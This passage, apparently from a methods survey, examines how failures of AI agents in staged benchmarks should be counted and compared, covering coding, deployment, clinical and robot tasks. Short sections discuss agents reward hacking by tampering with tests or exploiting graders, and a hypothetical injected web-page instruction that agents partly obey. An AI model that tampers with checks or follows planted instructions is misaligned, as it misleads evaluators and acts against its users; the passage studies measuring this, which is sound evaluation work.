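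In the standard setting, the main point of failure moves from finding the file to writing the patch as the models get larger. The last two rows of this table follow from the published percentages, again on the assumption that successful runs pass every stage:

| | 30B | 120B | 550B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 25.2% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Finding the file, share of failures | 56% | 44% | 16% |
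| Writing the patch, share of failures | 32% | 45% | 65% |
| Patch failures per 100 tasks | 24 | 25 | 22 |
| Patch failures / runs that reached this stage | 121 / 255 (47%) | 125 / 351 (36%) | 111 / 452 (25%) |

From the smallest model to the largest, patch failures double as a share of all failures, hardly change in number per 100 tasks, and fall by almost half as a share of the tasks that reach the patch stage. The larger models write wrong patches about as often per task because they reach that stage on many more tasks. As with GPT-5, they probably also reach it on harder bugs, in which case the fall in the failure rate at that stage understates their improvement.

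Fan and colleagues also changed the harness while keeping the model the same. The harness normally asks the model to write a plan and keeps showing it the current version. Without this feature, the 30B model tended to stop early: its median run fell from 40 turns to 5, and the share of runs that ended without any edit rose from 28% to 69%. Patch failures fell from 32% to 18% of all failures, mainly because fewer runs got as far as writing a patch. The drop is not evidence that the model wrote better patches without a plan, since 78 of the 151 runs that reached that stage failed, or 52%, compared with 47% before, a difference small enough to be chance.

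In another experiment, Fan and colleagues removed the special tools for reading, searching and editing files, so the models had to do everything through shell commands. Mistral Medium 3.5 then solved 45% of the bugs, down from 69%. Patch failures fell from 60% to 45% as a share of its failures, but their rate among runs that reached the patch stage rose from 21% to 34%.

The researchers are right that most of the damage came before the patch, since failures to find the file rose from 25 to 113. But the model also did worse after finding the right lines. At least 26 of the runs that got that far never edited a file. The special tools had also checked edited Python files for simple errors, so losing those checks may have made some patches worse.

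### Graders that check one thing at a time

In coding studies, researchers usually assign the stages after the run, but some benchmarks build them into the grading. In *FDE-Bench*, Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had seven models write the configuration files that turn an application's code into a running service. A program rebuilds each submission from scratch. The software has to build, and the service has to start and stay ready, before the program checks whether the service behaves correctly and conforms to the specification (for example, whether it runs the required number of copies).

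The models made 952 runs, of which 313 failed: 52 at build, 110 at readiness, 97 at behaviour and 54 at conformance. Ding and colleagues had predicted that the most common problem would be software that builds but doesn't run, and readiness was the largest category. It had more failures than behaviour only because more runs reached the readiness check. The failure rates were nearly the same, at 12.2% of the 900 runs that reached readiness and 12.3% of the 790 that reached behaviour.

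Conformance is harder to judge from the labels because a run that fails both the conformance and behaviour checks counts only as a behaviour failure. We can recover the missing cases from the published scores. A service earns 0.5 points for becoming ready, plus 0.25 for each of these two checks it passes. Given the seven models' average scores, 19 of the 97 runs with behaviour failures must also have failed conformance. The true number of conformance failures is therefore 73 out of 790, or 9.2%.

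The 110 runs that failed at readiness have no test results to recover, because a service that keeps crashing cannot answer a test request. About a third of all 313 had reached a limit on steps or time, so some of the failed runs might have got further with higher limits.

*ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more severe bottleneck. Its agents analysed hospital records, including notes, scans and heart recordings from different visits. An evaluation program checked, in a fixed order, whether each submission included all the required files, concerned the right patient and episode of care, used observations from the right period, contained a valid analysis, and gave the correct final answer. An agent could fail the episode check, for example, by linking a chest X-ray to more than one hospital admission.

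Of 1,010 runs, 932 had complete files and 899 also had the right patient, but only 59 passed the episode check as well. The other 840, or 83% of all runs, first failed there. No run passed the analysis check, so the remaining 59 runs, 6% of the total, must all have failed on either timing or analysis. Zhu and colleagues warn against concluding from the small number of late first failures that the agents handled timing or analysis correctly, because earlier failures can mask later defects. If developers fixed only the agents' choice of episode, the number of fully valid analyses might stay at zero.

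These agents usually finished their work after the mistake, which is not possible when a service never starts, and about 5% of the 1,010 final answers were still correct. An evaluator could therefore check the timing and the analysis in all the submitted files, though that would not show how an agent would have analysed the right hospital stay.

These figures are of little use for comparing weaker and stronger agents. They pool results from ten combinations of two models and five harnesses, none of which produced a fully valid workflow on more than 8% of the benchmark's tasks. The best system Zhu and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6-Sol with the Codex harness, did so on 29%, but the analysis of first failures doesn't include it.

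### Unsafe behaviour that takes skill

Some failures are possible only after an agent has done something well. In the failure that gives *Coherence Collapse* its name, the agent reaches the right code and then loses its own progress, so an agent that never finds the file cannot fail this way. In 97 runs, the agent wrote something close to the reference patch and later overwrote or spoiled it. In five of these, it had written the reference patch exactly, and all five discarded versions passed the tests when the researchers submitted them.

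Harmful behaviour can also require competence. Suppose evaluators plant an instruction on a web page to test whether agents will follow it against their user's wishes. In 100 runs, a weaker agent starts to follow the instruction 50 times but completes it only 5 times, because it keeps getting lost on the website. A stronger agent starts 20 times and completes it 16 times. The stronger agent looks about three times as dangerous if we count completed attacks, but much safer if we count the runs in which each agent started to obey. Starts are better evidence of how easily an agent can be misled, while completed attacks measure the harm it would do at present. The weaker agent's low number of completed attacks therefore offers little reassurance, as with the agent that never reached the delete button.

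Similar problems arise with reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score in a way the evaluators didn't intend, for instance by tampering with the tests. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) discuss a METR report on advanced models that exploited the evaluation software or the visible tests instead of doing the task. They treat these cases as examples from particular tasks and harnesses, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is. On the related question of whether models can tell that they are being evaluated, they ask for explicit conditions, denominators and scoring procedures. Reports of reward hacking need a denominator too, and for comparing models, an obvious choice is the number of runs in which the model had an opportunity to cheat.

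Part of that opportunity comes from the benchmark. In an audit of an early version of FDE-Bench, Ding and colleagues found that the specifications given to agents contained 58 of the 61 values that the hidden checks looked for. A simple program that copied the specifications into its answers could solve the pilot tasks. A second audit found that the agents' processes had access to part of the grading system. The researchers fixed both problems. After the fixes, an agent that would have exploited these flaws could look just as honest as one that wouldn't have. A drop in reward hacking between two versions of a benchmark therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models have improved.

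How often an agent tampers with tests depends partly on how far it gets. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 coding tasks and can tamper with the tests only after they get the software running. The weaker agent gets the software running in 20 runs, solves 5 of those tasks honestly and tampers in 4 others. The stronger agent gets it running in 80 runs, solves 60 honestly and tampers in 12 others.

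| Runs with tampering, as a fraction of | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 4 / 100 (4%) | 12 / 100 (12%) |
| Runs that got the software running | 4 / 20 (20%) | 12 / 80 (15%) |
| Those of them without an honest solution | 4 / 15 (27%) | 12 / 20 (60%) |

The stronger agent looks worse by the first measure, slightly better by the second and much worse by the third. The first measure is the right one for predicting how often tampering will occur on similar tasks. The choice between the other two for comparing the agents' willingness to cheat depends on what counts as an opportunity. An agent that has already found an honest solution has little reason to tamper, which is a reason to use the third measure. But that measure compares the agents on different tasks, since the ones the stronger agent couldn't solve are probably harder.

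## Comparing agents on stages they both reached

When two agents reach a stage on different tasks, the natural remedy is a matched comparison, which uses only the stages that both agents reached on the same task. This requires a record of how far every run got on every task. Wang and colleagues have such a record for the eight robot-controlling agents in their Embodied First Exam.

### How the exam records progress

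The failure analysis covers 427 hard tasks. For each task, a language model made a task graph, which lists the changes in the world that the task requires and the order in which they must happen. In one task, a robot has to carry a tomato and a carton of milk from a car into a fridge. It can't put either item away until it has opened both the garage door and the fridge, and it can't close the fridge for the last time until both items are inside, but it can close the car at any point. The graphs have 5.6 stages on average and also list the contact each stage needs, such as a grasp by the gripper.

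A failed run has at most one failure stage, and a run reaches a stage if it meets the stage's condition or fails there. Each run also has up to two failure-mode labels. In a "lost hold", the robot had the object and then dropped it or let it slip. In a "failure to make contact", the robot never made the contact that the stage needed, for instance because the gripper closed on nothing.

GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the graphs and most of the labels from replay videos and logs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the other labels and reviewed all of them. Wang and colleagues checked earlier versions by hand and added the errors they found to the prompts as worked examples.

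The counting rules affect the failure rates. If a condition already holds at the start, such as a fridge being closed, the stage counts as reached even if the robot never goes near the fridge. Agents fail at 7% of the door-closing and lid-closing stages they reach when these cases are included, and at 19% when they are excluded. Including them favors an agent that achieves little else, because they make up a larger share of the stages it reaches.

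Some later errors also go uncounted. In a lunch-box packing task, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both tipped the robot over on the way to the fridge. The fall counted as GPT-6 Astra's failure. Opus had already failed at an earlier stage, when it dropped a sandwich behind the box and left it there, so its fall doesn't count against it at any stage.

### Lost holds and missed contact

The exam has an easier and a harder main setting. In the Privileged setting, the agent can read the exact position of every object and start over as often as it likes. In the Standard setting, it has only the robot's cameras and sensors, and usually cannot start over. Some tasks also have a Realtime version of the Standard setting, in which the simulation keeps running while the agent reasons. These are the results for two failure modes in the Standard and Realtime settings, with the three strongest agents first:

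| | Lost hold, share of failed runs | Lost hold, per grasp stage reached | No contact, share of failed runs | No contact, per contact stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 17.4% | 5.6% | 9.8% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.6% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 4.4% | 10.1% | 3.7% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 8.1% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.5% | 8.1% | 18.7% | 11.9% |
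| Qwen3.8 Max | 7.2% | 8.4% | 20.3% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 9.4% | 8.9% | 21.2% | 16.0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 10.8% | 9.8% | 24.2% | 18.5% |

GPT-6 Astra, the agent with the highest success rate, lost its hold in 5.6% of the grasp stages it reached, compared with 7.5% for the other seven agents together. Yet losing hold accounts for a larger share of its failures than of any other agent's, because it had many more chances to drop something. Qwen3.8 Max has the smallest share. The published percentages imply that GPT-6 Astra lost its hold in about 55 runs and reached about 980 grasp stages, while Qwen3.8 Max lost its hold in about 31 runs and reached about 370.

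The 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.2 to 3.6 percentage points in GPT-6 Astra's favour. The data therefore don't establish that it does better than the others on this measure, but if it does worse, the gap is probably very small. Only Gemini 4 Argon has a lower rate, and the analysis excludes 45 of that model's failed runs in these settings because a content filter had ended the session.

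Dividing by the number of grasp stages reached may not correct the drop rates enough. An agent can only drop an object it has picked up, and at some of those stages the gripper never closed on anything. If GLM 5.3 Flash misses contact as often at grasp stages as at contact stages in general, it grasped the object at about 81% of the grasp stages it reached and dropped it in about 12% of those cases. The same adjustment raises GPT-6 Astra's rate only from 5.6% to 5.8%.

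Correcting for stages reached widens the gap between the tiers on missed contact. GLM's share is 2.5 times GPT-6 Astra's, but its rate per stage reached is 6.6 times as high. The weaker agents have more failed runs, which lowers their shares, and reach fewer stages, which raises their rates. The weaker tier's pooled rate is 11 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of 9 to 13. Its rate is also higher in all 19 suites (groups of related tasks) where each tier reached at least 20 contact stages.

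Selection effects could also distort this gap. If the weaker agents reach mostly the easier stages, their true rate of missed contact is even higher than it looks. A more serious objection is that some later stages hardly require new contact. In one suite, a robot hand moves a tool through dozens of target positions, each counted as a stage, and it can pass many of them without changing its grip. Strong agents would gain easy successes this way. But runs in the Standard setting reached only 534 of these path-following stages. Even if the three strongest agents had reached all 534, excluding these stages would raise the agents' pooled rate from about 3% to about 4%, still far below the weaker agents' 14%.

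The exam gives less information about rule-breaking. Broken task rules, such as touching an object the robot must avoid, make up a larger share of GPT-6 Astra's failures than of any other agent's. However, GPT-6 Astra has 4.4 such failures per 100 runs and Qwen has 4.5. GPT-6 Astra usually gets further, so it probably has more opportunities to break a rule. If so, it may well be the more careful of the two.

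### One agent in two settings

Wang and colleagues use a matched comparison to compare the two settings rather than the agents. They wanted to know at which stages performance drops most when an agent loses the exact positions and the chance to start over. They call a stage precise if the robot has to fit parts tightly together, bring something into an exact position, follow a set path, or touch a moving object. A coarse stage needs only, for example, a grasp or an object placed anywhere inside a container.

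| | Failure rate, Privileged | Failure rate, Standard | Rise, in points | Rise where the same agent reached the same stage in both settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise stages | 22% | 56% | 34 | 25 |
| Coarse stages | 22% | 38% | 16 | 15 |

Matching reduced the rise in failure rate at precise stages from 34 points to 25, but the 9-point difference may not all be a selection effect, because matching also changed the mix of stages. Path-following stages make up 38% of the matched precise stages, and their failure rate rises by only 11 points. Without them, the matched rise is 33 points. Matching made little difference for several other precise types. The failure rates for striking, assembling, catching and adjusting an object's pose rise by 39 to 46 points before matching and by 35 to 41 after it.

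The mix of agents may also have mattered. The analysis excludes 422 Privileged runs in which the agent never submitted an answer, and about two thirds of these came from the weaker tier. The unmatched Privileged figures therefore include too few failures by weaker agents, which makes the increase from the Privileged to the Standard setting look larger. Matching by agent evens out the mix.

The main finding holds in every version. After matching, the failure rate rises by 10 points more at precise stages than at coarse ones (95% interval 5 to 16), or by 18 points more without the path-following stages. But the agent is the same on both sides of the comparison, so this finding is about the effect of the setting. It doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra is better than Kimi 3.1 Pro at inserting a key.

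To find out which missing features mattered, the researchers gave some of them back to GPT-6 Astra. On the 391 tasks with both settings, it solved 28% in the Standard setting and 77% in the Privileged setting. Letting it look up the exact state of every object raised the Standard rate to 45%, giving it unlimited resets instead raised it to 53%, and adding both raised it to 68%. With resets, the agent could also save the simulator's state and return to it later. Of the successes with resets, 66% came in an episode that started from a saved state, so the agent had retried a hard stage without repeating everything before it.

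The researchers then looked at how many of the agent's earlier failures each feature turned into successes. Rerunning only the failures creates another selection problem, because some will succeed by luck. As a control, they used a run with neither feature, whose only change was that the interface no longer told the agent when it had succeeded. At precise stages, the agent solved 19% of the 91 earlier failures in the control run, compared with 21% with object states and 36% with resets. At coarse stages, the figures were 14%, 34% and 44%.

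When GPT-6 Astra fails at a precise stage, it can sometimes succeed after several tries, and knowing exactly where everything is doesn't help much alone. We can't use these retries to compare agents, though, because each agent would return to states it had produced and chosen itself. For a fair comparison, the evaluator would have to give both agents the same states.

### Two agents on the same tasks

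In principle, it is simple to restrict a comparison of two agents in the same way, to the stages both reached. In one Standard task, a robot has to fetch a cereal box and a bowl from a closed cabinet, set them on the counter, and shut the cabinet. GPT-6 Astra opened the cabinet, moved the cereal and then let the bowl slip. Kimi 3.1 Pro opened the cabinet but never got hold of the cereal. A matched comparison would include opening the cabinet, where both succeeded, and moving the cereal, where only Kimi failed. It would leave out the bowl, because we don't know what Kimi would have done with it. Qwen3.8 Max never opened the cabinet, so comparing either agent with Qwen would leave out the cereal as well.

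We then count each agent's failures on the shared stages across all tasks and divide by the number of those stages. The shared stages correspond to the always-survivors in medicine. Because Wang and colleagues released both the labels and the runs, anyone can do this calculation for any pair of agents.

The paper's closest analysis to this compares GPT-6 Astra with each weaker agent on the tasks that both failed. Between 9% and 10% of GPT-6 Astra's failures on these tasks lack contact, compared with 19% to 25% of the weaker agent's. The tasks are the same, so the gap can't come from GPT-6 Astra having failed on harder ones. But the two agents usually failed at different stages. Among jointly failed tasks with at least three stages, excluding ties, GPT-6 Astra reached more stages than the weaker agent in 92% to 100% of cases. The contact percentages also cover only failures, so they leave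 out the many times GPT-6 Astra made contact in tasks that it went on to solve.

The first stage of each task provides better evidence, because no earlier failure can keep an agent from attempting it. In the Standard setting, 62% of the weaker agents' failures with a known stage are at the first stage, compared with 41% for the three strongest. The weaker agents also fail far more of their runs, so they must fail at first stages more often per run. All eight agents attempted the same tasks, so this looks like a real difference between the tiers, though it isn't evidence about later stages.

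In the Standard setting, two agents that fail at the same stage share a failure mode in only 40% of cases. The other 60% may not reflect differences between the agents, because two runs by the same agent might differ just as often. We would need several runs per agent to know.

### What matching cannot fix

Stages that both agents reach come disproportionately from tasks that are easy for the weaker agent. In the earlier example, two agents each attempt 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard tasks. The weaker agent passes stage 1 on 80% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, and the stronger agent on 95% and 90%. If their results are otherwise independent, both agents reach stage 2 on about 760 easy tasks and 90 hard ones. At stage 2 they are equally able, each failing on 10% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, so both fail on 14% of these shared tasks. Matching therefore removes the false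 gap that appears when each agent is judged on every task it took to stage 2, where the weaker agent fails on 14% and the stronger agent on 29%.

Suppose instead that the stronger agent is better at stage 2 and fails on only 30% of the hard tasks. If both agents could attempt stage 2 on every task, the stronger one would fail on 20% and the weaker one on 30%. On the shared tasks, the rates are 12% and 14%. The comparison is fair for those tasks, but most of the stronger agent's advantage is on tasks where the weaker agent never reaches stage 2. If task difficulty was recorded, an evaluator can give the 90 hard tasks more weight and recover the 10-point gap, though with a much larger margin of error.

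Chance also affects which tasks are shared, since each agent made only one run per task and setting. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which repeated runs on four tasks, found that 42% of the agent configurations tested on a task finished it in some runs but not in others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) ran five agents five times on professional tasks. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of the tasks changed category (pass, partial or fail) between runs. Repeating the exam would therefore produce a somewhat different set of shared stages.

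This kind of luck makes a matched comparison less precise but doesn't necessarily bias it. If the weaker agent gets through a hard first stage by luck, and that luck doesn't affect later stages, its result at the second stage is as informative as any other. The comparison is biased if the luck also helps at the next stage. For example, a robot that happens to grasp the rope near its end will also find the next hole easier to thread.

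Different agents reach a stage in different states, and so does the same agent on different runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run of each task was counted. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that repeated runs in those traces diverge within the first few percent of their tokens.

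Agents may differ systematically in the conditions they face when they reach a stage. A careless agent might reach the bowl after knocking it onto its side, while a careful one finds it upright. A matched comparison would count a dropped bowl as the careless agent's failure at that stage, even if it handles upright bowls well. This doesn't matter for predicting how often the agent will finish the job, but it could badly mislead someone judging whether the agent is bad at handling bowls.

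### When a related model writes the labels

GPT-6.1 Sol, which wrote most of the labels, belongs to the same family as GPT-6 Astra. It couldn't change which agents passed, because a program checks that, but it could have been lenient when labeling where or how GPT-6 Astra failed.

Model judges do sometimes favour answers from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge pairs of answers, and found that answers got 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from a judge of their own family than from the other judges. This measurement also relied on a kind of matching, because it compared different judges on the same family's answers. Comparing how a single judge treats different families can make a judge from a strong family seem biased merely because that family writes good answers. By that measure the Qwen judge looked heavily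 biased and the Yi judge almost neutral, but the matched comparison showed that their biases were nearly equal.

Not all judges show this bias. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families after controls for quality, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026) replaced a GPT judge with a Claude judge on 58 questions, and the ranking of the five systems stayed the same. If anything, the GPT judge had scored Claude Code's answers higher than the Claude judge did.

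These studies concern the scoring of answers, so we can't apply their numbers to labels for dropped bowls. But favouritism towards GPT-6 Astra can hardly explain the result on missed contact, because Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon come from other families and have almost equally low rates. The result on lost holds is more fragile, since GPT-6 Astra's rate is only 1.9 points below that of the other agents. Kimi 3.1 Pro has the lowest rate of missed contact in the weaker tier, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled all of its runs, so part of Kimi's lead over the other weaker agents could come from the labeller. Having both labelling models label the same sample of runs, without the agents' names, would show how much the choice of labeller affects the rates.

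## Experiments that start agents at a later stage

A matched comparison leaves out every task on which the weaker agent never reached the stage being compared. Evaluators can fill that gap with a prepared start, in which they do the early work themselves. In the parking-permit task, they would log in and hand the open form to each agent. Each agent then attempts the form on every website, so evaluators can see how it handles the form even where it would have failed earlier, and the task mix is the same for both agents.

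In the earlier example, the two agents are equally good at stage 2. With prepared starts on every task, both would fail at that stage 30% of the time, which is the right figure for comparing their ability there. When the weaker agent has to get through stage 1 first, its stage 2 failure rate is 14%, which is the figure that predicts what its users will see.

### The milestone method

Safety evaluators have used prepared starts to study dangerous tasks that agents almost never complete. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues divided such tasks into milestones with a fixed order. They started the agent at each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, ran it there several times, and multiplied the success rates:

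P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Suppose an agent passes each of four milestones 20% of the time, and so completes one run in 625. If an evaluator makes 100 full runs, there is an 85% chance that none succeeds, and on average fewer than one will reach the fourth milestone. If the evaluator instead starts 25 runs from prepared states at each milestone, they can expect about five of each 25 to pass that milestone.

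In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method on ten tasks that agents could complete often enough for the true success rate to be measured. They ran each task 100 times from the beginning and 100 times from each milestone, mostly with GPT-4o. They took the starting states from the agent's own successful runs, whereas Phuong and colleagues had used human-written solutions.

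The estimates were good under strict grading, where a full run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right value for every milestone in the right order. The true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on one of ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside on seven, and the method consistently underestimated success. Agents can often solve a task without following the evaluator's milestones. These tasks were chosen so that each step depends on the one before, so the error is probably larger on more open-ended work.

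The criticism applies to the product, not to the success rate at any one milestone. The product could still distort a comparison of whole tasks, because a stronger agent may know more ways around a milestone, and the method would then underestimate that agent more. The product can also be too high, as it was for the MODULAR-Agent in the building-to-building robot missions.

For milestones that an agent never passed, Phuong and colleagues had a human expert look through the model's proposed actions, in order of probability, and pick the first useful one. If that was the i-th proposal, they multiplied the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). This halves the estimate even when the first proposal is useful, so five such steps reduce it by a factor of 32. Højmark and colleagues found that the method underestimated success on all ten tasks and that its estimates were only weakly related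 to the true rates.

### When every run fails

On one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, which had four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at every milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) used forty failures of this kind to calculate how many attempts an agent could make and still have, with 97.5% confidence, at most a 1% chance of completing the task.

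If an agent passed each milestone 8.8% of the time, the chance of forty failures in forty starts would be 2.5%, so 8.8% is roughly the highest rate that is plausible given the record. An agent with these rates would complete about one full run in 16,600 and would need 166 full runs to have a 1% chance of at least one success.

The guarantee depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the record covers 169 tries at single milestones (185 with a computer-assisted proof). If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough, and the record covers only 10 tries. The same forty failures could therefore be reassuring about a task that locks the agent out after a mistake but of little use for one that lets it save its work.

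All these figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that in real use the agent never has a better chance at a milestone than it had from the prepared state. Their test doesn't check this assumption, which can fail if the agent learns from earlier attempts or if something unrecorded affects all the milestones together, much as frailty does. Suppose that 8.8% of machines are set up in a way that lets the agent pass every milestone, and that it passes none on the others. There would again be a 2.5% chance that forty prepared starts on different machines all fail, but a full run would succeed 8.8% of the time instead of once in 16,600.

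A record of failures is also a poor basis for comparing agents. By the same standard, ten failures in ten starts at one milestone are compatible with any success rate up to about 31%, so two agents that both fail all ten could differ widely in ability.

### Judging the same solutions

Suvarna and colleagues compared two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with public weights, on command-line tasks. They counted failures and also tested every model in the same situation.

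In the tally, all three models had much the same leading failure modes: repeating steps, disobeying the specification, and not checking their work well enough. Each appeared in a larger share of the small models' failed runs than of GLM-5.2's. The small models also failed more often, so these problems must have affected more of their attempts. But weak checking may have had little to do with why a run failed, and a model that never gets near a solution has little work worth checking.

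The researchers therefore tested the ability to recognise a correct solution separately. They had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each task 32 times, then asked every model to read the same 32 records and rate each attempt's chance of having passed. The highest-rated attempt counted as the model's choice. "Possible gain" in the table is the distance between choosing at random and always choosing a correct attempt where there is one:

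| Who chooses | Choice is correct, TBLite | Choice is correct, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Share of possible gain, TBLite | Share of possible gain, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 85.0% | 56.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% | 53% | 65% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% | 31% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% | 28% | 41% |
| Chance | 42.0% | 21.6% | 0% | 0% |

On one task, only one of the 32 attempts had worked. Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of them as successes, while GLM-5.2 picked the right one. GLM-5.2 also did better when the attempts came from the other two models, recovering 52% to 74% of the possible gain, while the small models recovered 22% to 47%.

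Earlier failures can't explain this difference, because every model read the same attempts. The difference is good evidence that GLM-5.2 is better at recognising a correct solution, but weaker evidence about model tiers in general, because the experiment included only one frontier model and two closely related small ones (Tmax-9B is a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B). The models also judged from text alone. An agent can execute tests during its own run, and a small model that reads records badly might do better with a test result. The experiment also doesn't measure how often unchecked errors spoil real runs, which depends on how often each model makes errors.

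Suvarna and colleagues also asked each model to predict its chance of success before it took any action, a point that every run reaches. On TBLite, the predictions were too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. Adding these errors to the actual success rates gives average predictions of about 86%, 77% and 80%. These averages are similar, so Qwen3.5-9B was the most overconfident mainly because it succeeded least often.

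### Supplying the plan

Evaluators can also remove the early part of a task by giving the model the result of that part. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) examined whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they make mistakes while carrying out a good plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge.

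All the models except the two smallest, which have 4 billion parameters each, got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Larger models went more turns without a mistake, even though they had no more planning to do than the smaller ones and no extra knowledge that was useful for the task.

The scoring counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't remove the later turns from the record. The models still faced different conditions in the later turns, because weaker models had more of their own mistakes in the conversation. Sinha and colleagues therefore rewrote the conversations to give every model a history with a chosen proportion of errors.

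After an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 still rose with model size, so the smaller models' earlier mistakes can't be the whole explanation. The largest models were nearly perfect. But they too became less accurate as the researchers added errors to the history, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. A clean history would therefore make some models look better than they are in use and make no difference for others. (Whether steps also get harder as a task goes on is a separate question for the next section.)

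Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn and be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, both 2025 models. If errors are independent and equally likely at each step, these results correspond to accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95% per step, so a small difference in ability at each step can lead to a large difference in how far agents get.

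A model must do well at such sums to complete long real tasks, but Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that this is not sufficient. Real tasks allow many possible actions and often have several good plans, so a model that departs from the supplied plan may still be right.

Researchers can also use recorded tasks to give every model the same later situation. Röder, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*, tested six older models on 490 actions from 90 recorded web tasks. A model that made a mistake on the first page of a task was still tested on the third. For each action, the model had to find the relevant elements of the page, turn its intention into an exact command, and choose among the commands it had produced for different parts of the page.

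Röder and colleagues describe the decline in accuracy across these stages as remarkably similar for all the models, and conclude that the bottlenecks lie in the task. The decline was similar in the earlier stages, with each model retaining between 77% and 85% of its initial accuracy after turning intentions into commands. After the final choice, however, GPT-4o retained 73% and InternVL2 only 43%. By then, each model was choosing among options it had produced itself, so the models no longer faced the same situations.

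### Restarting failed runs

First-failure labels are supposed to mark where a run went wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do. It takes failed runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, rebuilds the state of the machine after successive prefixes of each run, and lets the agent continue many times from each one. The value of a prefix is the fraction of its continuations that succeed. If the value falls from 50% after step 11 to 10% after step 12, the agent lost most of its chance of success at step 12.

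The main study covers 47 failed runs, all on tasks that the agent solved in two to six of its eight original attempts. Tracing each run took about 330 continuations. Four language models then read each transcript and tried to name the first mistake, giving 188 answers. Only 7 of these named the step where the agent's chance of success fell most. In 26 answers, the model found no mistake, and at 66% of the steps the models named, the agent's chance of success did not fall. A human annotator labelled some of the same runs, and 5 of the 10 labels that the researchers tested were also at steps with no drop.

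The judges were only partly responsible for this. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chance of success fell gradually, so no single step was decisive. And in simulations, even the full set of restarts identified the exact step of the largest drop only 28% of the time. But the judges' errors were also systematic. They placed 31% of their labels on edits to the code, whereas only 6% of the steps with the largest drop were edits and 81% were reads. Typically, the agent read something, adopted a wrong diagnosis, and later edited the code based on it. A tally of these labels would count many such runs as failures to write a correct fix, although the agent had gone wrong while it was still exploring.

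If an agent opens the right function but misunderstands the bug, most stage records show an editing failure. So although stronger coding agents have been found to fail mostly at the fix, many of those failures may be due to poor diagnosis.

Prefix values can also help decide when to restart a run. Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting once the agent's prospects had clearly worsened would raise the success rate on these tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the judges' labels would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points. In real restarts, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% when it continued the failing run. A second, weaker agent showed the same mismatch between the judges' labels and drops in prefix value, but it gained less from restarting because it often fails from a fresh start too.

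In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to repair failed runs as well as restart them. A language model proposed where a team of agents had gone wrong and rewrote the plan or the instruction at that point, and the team continued from there. This turned 18% of the failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. Some of these successes may be luck, since failed runs sometimes succeed when simply repeated. They also found that different repairs could rescue the same run. If either of two repairs is enough, it makes little sense to ask which of the two mistakes caused the failure.

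### Handing one model's work to another

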